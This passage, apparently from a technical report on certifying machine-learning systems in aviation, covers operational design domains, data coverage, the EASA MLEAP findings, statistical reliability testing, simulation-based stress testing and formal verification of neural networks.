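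*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an approach that is one of the foundations of ED-324. Under this approach, the parameters usually fall into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as rain or brightness. Operational parameters include altitude, speed and bank angle. Health parameters specify whether the function must still work with, for example, a failed sensor.

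An ODD also has to record how its parameters depend on each other. For example, the speeds at which an aircraft may fly depend on its altitude, so the permitted combinations form an irregular area inside the rectangle defined by the speed and altitude ranges. A developer who lists only the ranges will include combinations that never occur or that are dangerous.

When the sensor is a camera, the developer must also translate the operating conditions into properties of the image, because the network receives pixels rather than distances or angles. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), by Cappi, Cohen and colleagues from Airbus and several French institutions, works through this step for a network that finds the runway during landing. It proposes projecting the geometry of the approach into the image to find where the runway can appear. Weather is harder, because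 the developer has to translate mist or sunshine into properties such as contrast and brightness, and justify the translation.

A model's limitations can also lead developers to narrow the operating conditions. An ordinary object detector cannot reliably tell which of two parallel runways the aircraft should use, so Cappi and colleagues restricted the ODD to approaches with one candidate runway, fully in view and with standard markings at its threshold. Such restrictions make it easier to cover the operating conditions with data, but the system's designers have to agree to them because they make the product less useful.

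### Every condition, in the right proportions

A data set is complete if it covers all the conditions in the ODD. It is representative if it covers the full range of each parameter and the values occur in the specified proportions. A complete set may still include snow far more often than specified, and a set with the specified proportions may have no example of a rare combination of conditions.

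Some invented figures show why a safety argument needs both properties. Suppose 98 per cent of approaches take place in daylight and 2 per cent at dusk, and the network misses 1 runway in 1,000 in daylight but 1 in 20 at dusk. The overall error rate is the sum of each condition's share multiplied by its own error rate:

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002

A test set with equal numbers of daylight and dusk pictures would give a rate of about 0.026, 13 times the true rate. A set with only daylight pictures would give 0.001, half the true rate, and would not show that the network is 50 times worse at dusk. The data need to be representative because aviation's failure targets are averages per flight hour, and complete because a fleet will eventually meet the rare conditions.

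The two properties conflict. A representative set of 10,000 pictures contains about one example of a condition that occurs once in 10,000 approaches, which is too few to train on or to measure. EASA's *MLEAP Final report* concludes that developers have to over-represent rare cases and justify the trade-off. In testing, a developer can ease the problem by measuring the error rate in each condition separately and weighting the results as in the sum above. But this requires reliable figures for how often each condition occurs in service.

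It has also been unclear which data need these properties, and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* listed this as an open problem in 2021. According to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), EASA now expects the training, validation and test sets all to be representative, whereas the other standards and literature consider only training data. The test set seems the most important of the three, because a good test set can reveal the poor model that a poor training set tends to produce, but little later in the process will reveal a poor test set.

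### Counting the pictures

Cappi and colleagues describe the approach to a runway with six parameters. Dividing each parameter's range into five equal bins gives a simple measure of coverage.

| Parameter | Range | Width of each bin |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | 0.58 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° | 0.32° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | 1.6° |
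| Yaw (nose left or right) | −10° to 10° | 4° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° | 1.6° |
| Roll (bank) | −10° to 10° | 4° |

One picture for each combination of bins comes to 5⁶ = 15,625 pictures. One picture gives little information about an error rate, and 100 per combination would come to more than 1.5 million pictures for a single runway in one kind of light. Each additional parameter with five bins multiplies the total by five.

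Testers of conventional software often settle for pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of bins from two different parameters to appear together in at least one picture. Six parameters can be paired in 15 ways, and each pairing has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of bins, so there are 375 pairs to cover. Each picture has a value for every parameter, so it covers 15 pairs. Full pairwise coverage therefore needs at least 375 ÷ 15 = 25 pictures, and an arrangement called an orthogonal array achieves this minimum. Even with 100 pictures for each of the 25 six-parameter combinations in the array, the set needs only 2,500.

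Pairwise coverage leaves gaps among combinations of three or more bins. The 25 pictures contain only 500 of the 2,500 possible combinations of three. Suppose the network fails to find the runway only when the aircraft is close, left of the centreline and pointing further left, so that the runway is near one edge of the picture. No two of these conditions are enough to cause the error, so a set with full pairwise coverage could easily miss it. Covering all combinations of three takes at least 125 pictures, which is still a small set, but leaves the same problem with combinations of four. Pairwise testing suits conventional software because many faults depend on only one or two settings. There is less reason to expect this of a network, because its output depends on everything in the picture at once.

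Dependencies between parameters complicate the count. With a narrow lens, some extreme combinations put part of the runway outside the picture, so the ODD does not apply to them. The developer has to exclude those combinations and cover the remaining pairs another way.

Even with enough data for each range of operating conditions, the data may lack variety. Cappi and colleagues warn that thousands of pictures of one runway may be too alike to count as independent, while a few dozen per runway may miss the extremes. Their data set therefore uses airports around the world, with different surfaces and surroundings.

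### What the MLEAP project found

EASA's MLEAP project tested whether existing methods can measure any of this on real aviation tasks. It had a budget of 1.475 million euros, according to EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023). The final report gives the views of the contractors, and EASA does not vouch for them. They used three cases, each with its own target:

- Transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with at most 10 per cent of words wrong, despite noise and different accents.
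- Finding dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, with 95 per cent accuracy.
- Replacing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, with a network that reproduces them completely.

The team identified more than 15 factors that affect the assessment of completeness and representativeness, and reviewed over 80 publications on the subject. It tried the most promising methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and finally on the three cases. The methods included entropy, which measures how evenly samples are spread over the possible values, and neuron coverage, which measures how much of a network the data activate.

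The team rejected few of the methods. They gave some useful information about tables and images, but the team's analysis of speech data produced nothing helpful. None of the methods could separate the factors that make a data set incomplete or unrepresentative, so experts still had to interpret the results. This is partly because an objective measure of completeness requires knowledge of the full range of conditions, which developers usually lack. The team advises using the ODD to specify the data in advance and the trained model's errors to find gaps afterwards.

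Mathematical limits on how much worse a model could do on new data than on its training data were informative for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures based on the size of a network's weights gave better scores to networks that generalised worse. In the ACAS Xu case, two attempts to correct for unbalanced data did not clearly improve generalisation. The team also pointed out that an accuracy of 95 per cent does not show which cases the model gets wrong. In the inspection case, the errors could be scattered among shallow dents, or they could include most of the lightning strikes.

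Robustness checks worked mostly near individual inputs. Checks across the whole operational design domain were possible only for some models with few inputs. The team compared three families of methods and recommends combining them. Statistical tests are the easiest to apply but can sample only a tiny part of a large input space. Mathematical proofs support stronger conclusions but are hard to scale. Field trials and expert judgement are practical but give less confidence, so the team would consider them for functions of low criticality.

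MLEAP therefore gave developers ways to look for problems and document the search, but not a coverage measure for which an authority could set a pass mark. The team thinks its methods work reasonably well for classification tasks and much less well for transcription.

### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Experts can't always write down the operating conditions in advance, particularly when the parameters depend on each other in complicated ways. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, another paper from DLR, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the ODD from records of operation.

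Their method centres a bell-shaped function on each recorded condition. The function equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new condition *x*, the method combines the values α₁(x) to α_N(x) from all *N* records into a single affinity:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If only two records are near enough to matter and contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The new condition belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. The developer sets this threshold using held-back records, so that no more than a chosen share of similar conditions, such as 10 per cent, will fall outside the ODD. The bells are wider where records are dense. If the developer also supplies forbidden conditions, the method narrows the nearby bells until all of those conditions fall outside the ODD.

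Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental collision-avoidance systems, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres, whose true ODD they could use for comparison. They used about 622,000 recorded conditions for the vertical system and about 386,000 for the horizontal one, and a million test conditions. Over 99 per cent of the conditions that the method accepted were truly inside the ODD, compared with 79 per cent (vertical) and 74 per cent (horizontal) if every test condition had been accepted. But at the 10 per cent setting, the method accepted only 59 per cent of the valid vertical conditions and 46 per cent of the valid horizontal ones, because the records did not cover large parts of the true ODD.

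A simpler approach is to draw the tightest convex shape around all the records, but this also encloses any holes in the data. When the researchers removed a region of the vertical system's data, the convex shape wrongly included 55 per cent of the test points in that region. Their method included 4 per cent, and about 0.5 per cent after they gave it points from the region marked as forbidden.

Wrongly excluding a valid condition is safer than wrongly including an invalid one, though a system that refuses half its valid conditions may not be worth buying. The records show what happened but not whether it was safe, so an unsafe condition in them stays in the ODD unless someone forbids it. Christensen and colleagues therefore present the method as a supplement to expert judgement and as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case. A completeness check will also prove very little if the developer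 derives the ODD from the same records that supply the training and test data, because the data will then cover the ODD almost by construction.

### Synthetic pictures

Rare conditions are expensive to photograph, and people have to label real pictures by hand. A simulator can place a virtual camera anywhere in the approach and calculate the positions of the runway's corners automatically, so a developer can fill a bin that has no real pictures. LARD, a public data set built by Cappi and colleagues, combines frames from YouTube landing videos with pictures from Google Earth Studio.

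Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so the team narrowed the ODD to clear daylight, although the ODD should have determined the choice of tool. The team has since added Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can vary the weather and light.

The researchers compared the runway's position, shape and apparent size in the synthetic and real pictures. In most pictures of both kinds, the height of the box around the runway is between 0.5 and 1.5 times its width. In the real pictures, the runway tends to be towards the lower right, apparently because of where people mount cameras in the cockpit. The real pictures came without distances, so the researchers used the time left before landing instead. They also found few pictures in which the runway appears very large, so the data may not cover positions close to the ground well.

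These comparisons cover geometry, but the main worries about synthetic images are texture, glare and camera noise, which a network may rely on without anyone noticing. Cappi and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether their synthetic images represent real ones. MLEAP's review covers statistical distances, which measure how much two datasets differ. A small distance is encouraging but does not prove that a network will behave the same way on both.

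A more direct test is to run the network on real pictures and on synthetic copies of the same approaches. If it misses 1 per cent of the synthetic runways and 4 per cent of the real ones, its error rate on synthetic pictures is too low to use without correction. The test works only for conditions that someone has photographed, so until real pictures of fog are available, it remains uncertain whether a network's performance in synthetic fog predicts its performance in real fog.

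### Conditions that nobody thought of

Every check so far compares data with an ODD, or one data set with another. If nobody considered low sun reflecting off a wet runway, the ODD will have no parameter for it and the test set may have no pictures of it, yet every bin in the coverage report will be full. Cappi and colleagues compare the training set with a test set that they assume faithfully represents the ODD, so their comparison could not reveal this gap.

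Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs novelties. They lie inside the ODD as written, but would lie outside it if the developer had included the missing parameter. A wrong range for a known parameter is less troublesome. In one of their examples, a developer specifies a take-off function for speeds up to Mach 0.4, but in operation heavy cargo aircraft often exceed this. The aircraft can detect the discrepancy because it measures its own speed, whereas it cannot check a parameter that the developer left out.

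Developers can search for missing parameters by examining the model itself. Cappi and colleagues sort what appears in a picture by how important it is to a person looking for a runway. The runway's outline and main markings are essential, tyre marks are helpful, and the colour of the surrounding vegetation should be irrelevant. If explanation tools show that the network relies on vegetation, the developer has found a bias and can change the training data. False alarms, such as mistaking a motorway for a runway, are also informative. This search can find dependencies that no expert predicted, but only in pictures the developer already has.

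Recordings from ordinary flights help with that limitation because they capture conditions whether or not anyone listed them. However, a method like that of Christensen and colleagues uses only the recorded parameters, so a camera's raw images are worth keeping as well. Developers can also narrow the ODD and fit a monitor that detects when the aircraft has left it, but a monitor that checks only the listed parameters will miss conditions that the ODD omits.

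How serious the objection is depends on the model's inputs. A collision-avoidance network may receive only a few numbers, such as the distance, speed and heading of another aircraft. A developer can therefore define the whole input space, and an unforeseen event can make the numbers false but cannot add a new kind of input. No practical list of parameters fully determines a camera picture, so for a vision model the claim of completeness ultimately rests on expert judgement and the variety of pictures collected so far. That may be adequate for a function whose failure is classified as minor or major, but it only weakly supports a claim about events rarer than one in 10 million flight hours.

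## Testing and statistical guarantees

Once a team has a test set that covers the operating conditions, it can estimate how often the model fails by counting failures on that set. The aircraft will meet situations that the test did not contain, but statistical methods can bound how far the estimate is likely to be from the true failure rate. They do this without examining the model's internals, so they work for a network of any size.

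A frozen network can have a failure rate even though it repeats its mistakes exactly. As Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, software is either right or wrong about each input, but its failures look random from outside because the inputs arrive unpredictably. The failure rate therefore depends on both the software and its surroundings, and it changes if the mix of inputs changes.

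### Trials without a failure

Suppose a function fails in a share *p* of trials, and the outcome of each trial is independent of the others. The function gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence chooses *n* so that a function as bad as *p* would survive the whole series at most 5 per cent of the time:

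(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small *p* gives n ≥ 3/p

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The 95 per cent means that the test would catch a function worse than *p* at least 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that a function that passes is good enough, because that also depends on how good such functions usually are.

The same rule holds for hours of operation. These are the results for the airliner targets for minor, major and catastrophic failure conditions:

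| Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Non-stop flying by one aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to complete the last row.

These are also the best cases, because they assume no failures during the test. One failure raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p, and two raise it to about 6.3/p. In practice, a developer who sees a failure will usually want to retrain the network. That produces a new function, so the tester strictly has to restart the count from zero.

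### Two papers from 1993

In a 1993 paper, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli then examined two ways of avoiding the wait. One is to extrapolate from the fall in a program's failure rate during debugging, as programmers remove its faults. They fitted a trend to the debugging record of a real program and found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults before the predicted failure rate was low enough. The last of these faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

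The other is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version is wrong once in a million runs and the errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. Testers can verify the one-in-a-million figure, but the three-in-a-trillion figure holds only if the errors really are independent, and testing for that takes as long as testing the whole system. If two versions actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no shared failure. Where researchers could measure shared errors, they found more than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the excess was large.

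Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that separately written programs fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. This applies at least as strongly to neural networks. If two networks are trained on the same pictures, and few of those pictures show wet runways at dusk, a vote between them will not help much in those conditions.

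Littlewood and Strigini's main result concerns an observer with no prior opinion about a program, who has watched it run for *t₀* hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another *t* hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. Anyone who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. A similar calculation applies to development methods. If a method has produced a good enough program in all of its *n* previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure, so a good record with a disciplined process supports only a modest claim about the next product.

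It is difficult to show beforehand that a product meets the one-in-a-billion target, but neither paper shows that the target itself is absurd. Littlewood and Strigini point out that it amounts to about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which is not excessively strict for one critical system among many.

Some conclude that because nobody can demonstrate the number, aviation is right to certify software on the quality of its development. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject that use of their argument. They see an honest calculation that shows limited grounds for confidence as a benefit, and say authorities could then decide openly how much risk to accept. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone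 can feasibly collect.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

An assessor usually has some beliefs about a system's failure rate before testing it. In Bayesian inference, the assessor expresses these beliefs as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with test results. But nobody can defend an exact prior for new software, and an over-optimistic one could make a poor system look safe.

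Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by asking for less. As Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain it, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the most pessimistic prior that agrees with them. For example, an assessor might be 90 per cent confident, from the development records and earlier tests, that a function fails at most once in a million hours. The requirement is one in 100,000. The most pessimistic reading puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly one in a million, and the other 10 per cent just on the wrong side of the requirement, where a bad function is hardest to expose. The odds that the function is good enough start at 9 to 1, and after *n* failure-free hours they are

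9 × e^(0.000009 × n)

For an assessor who starts with 90 per cent confidence, the odds reach 19 to 1, or 95 per cent, after about 83,000 hours instead of 300,000. An assessor who starts with 50 per cent confidence needs about 327,000 hours, slightly more than under the simple rule. If the target is one in a billion, and the assessor's belief is again ten times stricter than the target, the assessor who starts at 90 per cent still needs about 830 million hours.

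A bigger gain is possible if the assessor has grounds to believe that the software contains no dangerous faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer this as an account of why aviation's practice works. Let *P* be the probability that the software is free of faults that could cause a failure of the severity in question, and let *q* be its chance of failing on each flight if it is not. The probability of surviving *n* flights is then

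P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the flights accumulate, but the first does not. On this theory, DO-178C's objectives serve to raise *P*, and test flights guard against the possibility that the software still has faults. Suppose *P* is 99 per cent and the aircraft has made 1,000 flights without a failure. Even with the worst possible value of *q*, it has about a 99.3 per cent chance of completing the next 9,000, compared with the 10 per cent that Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer would give it.

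A successful aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more, too many to predict from 1,000. Rushby and colleagues argue that at certification an authority needs confidence only in the first six months of service by a small fleet. That service would then support a prediction for the next six months and a larger fleet, and so on. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work by Bishop and colleagues that formalises the idea for self-driving vehicles.

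However, the flights contributed only 0.3 points of the 99.3 per cent. The other 99 points were there before the first flight, and somebody had to justify them. A network that everyone expects to misread some pictures is not fault-free, so the assessor would have to argue that none of its errors can lead to the failure in question. Tests cannot show this, although a mathematical proof or the design of the surrounding system might. Even for conventional software, Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers what values of *P* they would assign, so the theory lacked measured inputs when they presented it.

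All of these calculations assume independent trials. Salako and Zhao studied what happens if an assessor doubts this, and found that in some scenarios a longer run without failures eventually lowers the assessor's confidence, because the same run would occur if each trial just repeated the outcome of the last. They conclude that testing is futile unless the assessor has a certain amount of confidence before it begins. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, repeat the warning that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. They also formulate a version of the problem that allows a limited number of future failures, which suits a trained model better than requiring none.

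### From a test set to new pictures

A team that tests a runway finder on single pictures will see some errors, so the zero-failure rule is no use to it. It needs to know how far the measured error rate could be from the true one. For a fixed model and *n* independent test pictures drawn from the same conditions as in service, a result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit:

probability that the two rates differ by more than ε ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

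Suppose the network misses 2 per cent of the runways in 10,000 pictures. Setting the right-hand side of the inequality to 5 per cent gives a margin ε of about 0.014, so the team can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true miss rate is below 3.4 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures, and a margin of one in 100,000 would take 18 billion. The number is this large because the inequality allows for the least favourable spread of errors, so it requires more pictures than necessary when errors are rare.

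The inequality holds only if the test pictures had no influence on the model. If a team tries 20 networks on the same test set and keeps the best, that network's score is probably due partly to chance. The team can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among the 20 candidates, which widens the margin from 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

Training also selects a network, but from far more candidates. A guarantee based on the training pictures alone has to allow for every network that training could have produced. With a million weights of 32 bits each, that is 2 to the power of 32 million networks. The same correction, applied to 10,000 training pictures, gives a margin of about 33. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a margin this wide guarantees nothing. Shrinking it to 0.014 would take some 60 billion pictures. More refined measures of a model's complexity account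 for the fact that many of these networks behave alike, but their margins are still too wide to be useful for large networks, as the MLEAP project found with deep ones.

EASA and Daedalean investigated generalisation in the joint project that produced the W-shaped process in 2020, using a visual landing aid as their example. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, report on a second project, which ended in 2021 and used a system that spots other aircraft. They accept that a team may evaluate several models on the test set, but only under careful control, because otherwise the guarantee may no longer hold. They also call it a prerequisite that inputs in service come from the distribution identified during development.

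The guarantee that works for a large network comes from a held-out test set. It takes little computation and does not depend on the number of weights, but it applies to single images rather than to the flights for which aviation sets its targets.

### From a picture to a flight

Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second during a one-minute approach, and the network gets one picture in 1,000 wrong. If the errors were independent and a single wrong picture were enough to cause a failure, the chance of a failure during the approach would be

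1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

A model with 99.9 per cent accuracy would then fail on nearly half of all approaches. To meet a target of one failure in 100,000 hours, it could get only about three pictures in 10 billion wrong.

Relying on a single picture would be unwise, so designers usually combine several. The system can require a number of detections before it acts, or it can use tracking, in which software predicts an object's position and corrects the prediction with each new picture. Combining pictures works very well against errors that vary randomly from one picture to the next. If each picture misplaces the runway by 10 metres in a random direction, averaging 25 pictures reduces the error to about 2 metres.

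Consecutive pictures are nearly identical, though, so a network that misreads one will probably misread the next. If glare shifts the estimate 10 metres to the left in all 25 pictures, the average is also 10 metres out, but a tracker that assumes the errors are independent reports an uncertainty of only 2 metres. A tracker can also keep reporting a false object, such as a motorway mistaken for a runway, and its smooth output may convince a pilot more than a flickering one would. Cima and colleagues therefore include the combination of a network with tracking in the safety assessment, along with the categories of error and the measurement of uncertainty.

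### A safety target for a no-entry sign

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a requirement on a network, step by step, from a safety target. Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, adapted an example from an earlier study of an aircraft emergency braking system. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for no-entry signs, and the system alerts the crew when they approach one. The pilot is still responsible for seeing the sign, so the failure condition is classified as minor and the target failure rate is one in 1,000 per flight hour.

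Pai uses a failure analysis to divide this target among the system's parts, which allows a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight for missed signs. A flight encounters two signs on average, so Pai halves the figure and requires that the system miss a sign on fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. Failure analyses normally leave out software errors, but Pai includes the network's errors because they have a long-run frequency for a given mix of inputs.

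The network must detect the sign within 85 metres at up to 30 knots. The pilot's three seconds of reaction and the braking use up about 66 of those metres, which leaves little more than a second and room for 12 pictures. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12, so it misses the sign only when the network fails on 7 or more. If the network misses each picture independently with probability *p*, the chance of this is the sum, for every *k* from 7 to 12, of

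(number of ways to choose k pictures from 12) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

For p = 0.1 the sum is about 0.00005, a quarter of what the target allows. The target is only just met at p = 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per picture in testing. He uses half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, which is 0.012, as the margin in Hoeffding's inequality. With a permitted error probability of one in 1,000, the test requires 26,393 independent pictures.

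These numbers are attainable, because a mediocre detector that misses one picture in ten can meet an aviation target, and the test set is no larger than many that researchers already use. The method also gives an auditor a reason why the threshold is 90 per cent rather than 80 or 99, which learning assurance does not provide.

The weak point is the independence assumption, as Pai acknowledges. He defends it by saying that he uses it only to set the requirements, and that verification must use realistic, dependent pictures. He also claims that the requirements meet the target by construction, but this is too strong. Suppose that low sun hides the sign on 1 taxi operation in 100, and that the network misses the sign in 90 per cent of the pictures from that operation and 9.2 per cent of the pictures from the other 99. The average is still 10 per cent, so the network satisfies the requirement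 on single pictures. Yet the system fails on nearly every operation with low sun, which is about 1 per cent of all operations and 50 times the target.

Testing whole encounters would expose this. By the 3/p rule, a target of 2 in 10,000 requires 15,000 independent encounters with a sign and no missed confirmations. Twelve pictures from one encounter count as one trial. Pai's requirements also leave out false alarms, which makes them too lenient. He plans to address false alarms in later work.

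### Searching for failures in a simulator

Recording 15,000 encounters is expensive, but a simulator can generate them overnight. Faster computers have removed the main obstacle discussed in the 1993 papers. A thousand computers, each running a simulation 1,000 times faster than real time, would simulate 3 billion hours in about four months.

Random simulation spends nearly all of its effort on uneventful flights, so adaptive stress testing searches for failures directly. Researchers used it early on to test prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu for drones. At each step of a simulated encounter, a search program chooses the disturbances, such as a gust, a sensor error or a turn by the other aircraft. It receives a high score if the two aircraft collide. Otherwise it loses points according to how far apart they stayed, which guides it towards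 collisions. It also loses points for improbable disturbances, so over many runs it learns to find failures that could plausibly happen. If one collision requires three disturbances that each have a probability of 1 in 100, and another requires six such disturbances, the first scores higher because its probability is one in a million rather than one in a trillion.

Engineers get a specific sequence of events that they can replay and try to prevent, often after a small fraction of the runs that random simulation would need. They do not get a failure rate, because many other sequences may also end in a collision. An unsuccessful search is only weak evidence of safety, since the program chose its trials instead of drawing them at random, so the 3/p rule does not apply. A related technique, importance sampling, does estimate a rate. The simulator makes a disturbance, say, 100 times as common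 as in reality, and the analyst counts each resulting failure as a hundredth of one. The estimate can still be far too low if the altered simulation rarely produces the conditions that cause failures.

Both techniques depend on the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that once many simulated tests can be run easily, the doubt is less about the number of tests than about the test equipment, including the program that checks each answer. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator fails to reveal a dangerous failure, billions of clean runs cannot raise confidence above about 99 per cent. As with synthetic pictures, developers can validate a simulator only for events common enough to appear in recordings. Validation is easier for a collision-avoidance network than for a camera, because aircraft motion is well understood.

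### The failure conditions within reach

For minor failure conditions, testing alone is enough. It takes 3,000 representative hours, or several thousand separate encounters. A company can collect these in a flight-test programme and repeat the tests after retraining.

Major failure conditions are near the limit of what testing can support, and the amount of testing needed depends heavily on how often the aircraft uses the function. Butler and Finelli noted that a system that rarely receives inputs is far quicker to test than one that receives ten a second. A runway finder that works once per flight, on flights of about an hour, needs 300,000 approaches to support a rate of one in 100,000. At three minutes each, that is 15,000 hours of video, which an airline fleet could record in a few months. Someone would still have to establish the right answer for every approach and show that the approaches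 were varied enough to count as independent. A function that runs throughout the flight needs the full 300,000 hours. On the lightest aeroplanes, where the target for a major condition is one in 10,000, the requirement of 300,000 falls to 30,000.

To show by testing that a system meets the target for hazardous conditions on an airliner, a developer would need 30 million failure-free hours, which no developer can collect before certification. Even the one-in-a-million target for a catastrophic condition on a small single-engine aeroplane would require 3 million failure-free hours.

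## Mathematical proof of network behaviour

A mathematical proof can show that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a stated region. For example, it could show that a collision-avoidance network never advises that the way is clear when another aircraft is dead ahead, close and approaching. The proof holds regardless of how often such encounters happen. It could therefore give grounds for believing that none of the network's errors leads to one particular failure. Testing cannot do this, because even a million successful test encounters don't establish what the network will do in the next one.

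Mathematical proof of a network's behaviour is called formal verification. Aviation already has guidance on formal methods in DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C. A frozen network is in one respect easier to verify than an ordinary program, because it consists only of multiplications, additions and a simple function, but these are repeated so many times that verification is difficult.

### A network small enough to check by hand

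Suppose a network receives an aircraft's sideways offset from the runway centreline, *x*, scaled so that −1 is the left edge of the permitted range and 1 the right edge. Its output *y* is the strength of the steering correction. It has two neurons, *a* and *b*:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

*y* must stay below 1.5 for every *x* from −1 to 1. A person can see that it does, because *y* is the size of the offset and cannot exceed 1, but a verification program has to establish this by calculation.

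The simplest calculation uses ranges in place of numbers. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, then *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails, although the requirement is true. The upper limit of 2 comes from adding the largest *a* to the largest *b*, which never occur together because *a* is 1 only when *x* is 1, and *b* is 1 only when *x* is −1.

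Splitting the problem into two cases fixes the proof. If *x* is between 0 and 1, *b* is exactly 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, *a* is exactly 0 and *y* is again at most 1. The two cases cover every permitted offset, so the proof is complete. If the limit had been 0.8, splitting could not have produced a proof, and the search would have ended with a counterexample such as *x* = 1.

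A second repair avoids the split by tracking how each neuron depends on *x*. For any *z* between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2, so a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (−x + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels the *x* and gives y ≤ 1, the exact answer. In a larger network, the small gaps between the lines and the true curves add up from layer to layer, so the program usually has to split cases as well.

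### Exact solvers and approximate ones

An exact solver searches for an input that breaks the requirement. In the example, it looks for an *x* between −1 and 1 that makes *y* at least 1.5. If it proves that no such *x* exists, the requirement holds.

One kind of exact solver works on logical formulas that contain arithmetic, a technique called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). It describes each neuron as an either-or: either the sum is positive and the output equals it, or the sum is negative and the output is zero. Another kind, mixed-integer programming, gives each neuron a switch *s* that can only be 0 or 1. For a neuron with sum *z* between −1 and 1 and output *h*, four inequalities are enough:

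h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ s, h ≤ z + 1 − s

When the switch is 1, the constraints force *h* to equal *z*, and when it is 0, they force *h* to be zero. Once all the switches are set, only linear inequalities remain, and computers solve these quickly. But *n* neurons have 2ⁿ possible switch settings. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the exponential growth in work to these either-or choices. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is very unlikely to exist.

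Approximate methods compute a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but may be too wide. If the whole range meets the requirement, so does the network. Abstract interpretation represents the range with shapes, such as boxes, or slanted boxes that preserve some of the links between neurons. Bound propagation uses straight lines like those in the example. *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (Urban, 2024) describes abstract interpretation as fully automatic and sound by construction but generally not complete. A sound method never declares a false property proved, and a complete one always reaches a verdict if given enough time.

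Most leading tools now combine the two. They try a fast approximation first. Where it fails, they split the input region or a neuron in two and repeat on each part. Tools that can split down to single neurons without limit are complete in principle, but in practice they run out of time. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) cites a comparison of verification methods for airborne collision avoidance that found no tool both complete and able to handle large problems.

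### Why collision avoidance came to use networks

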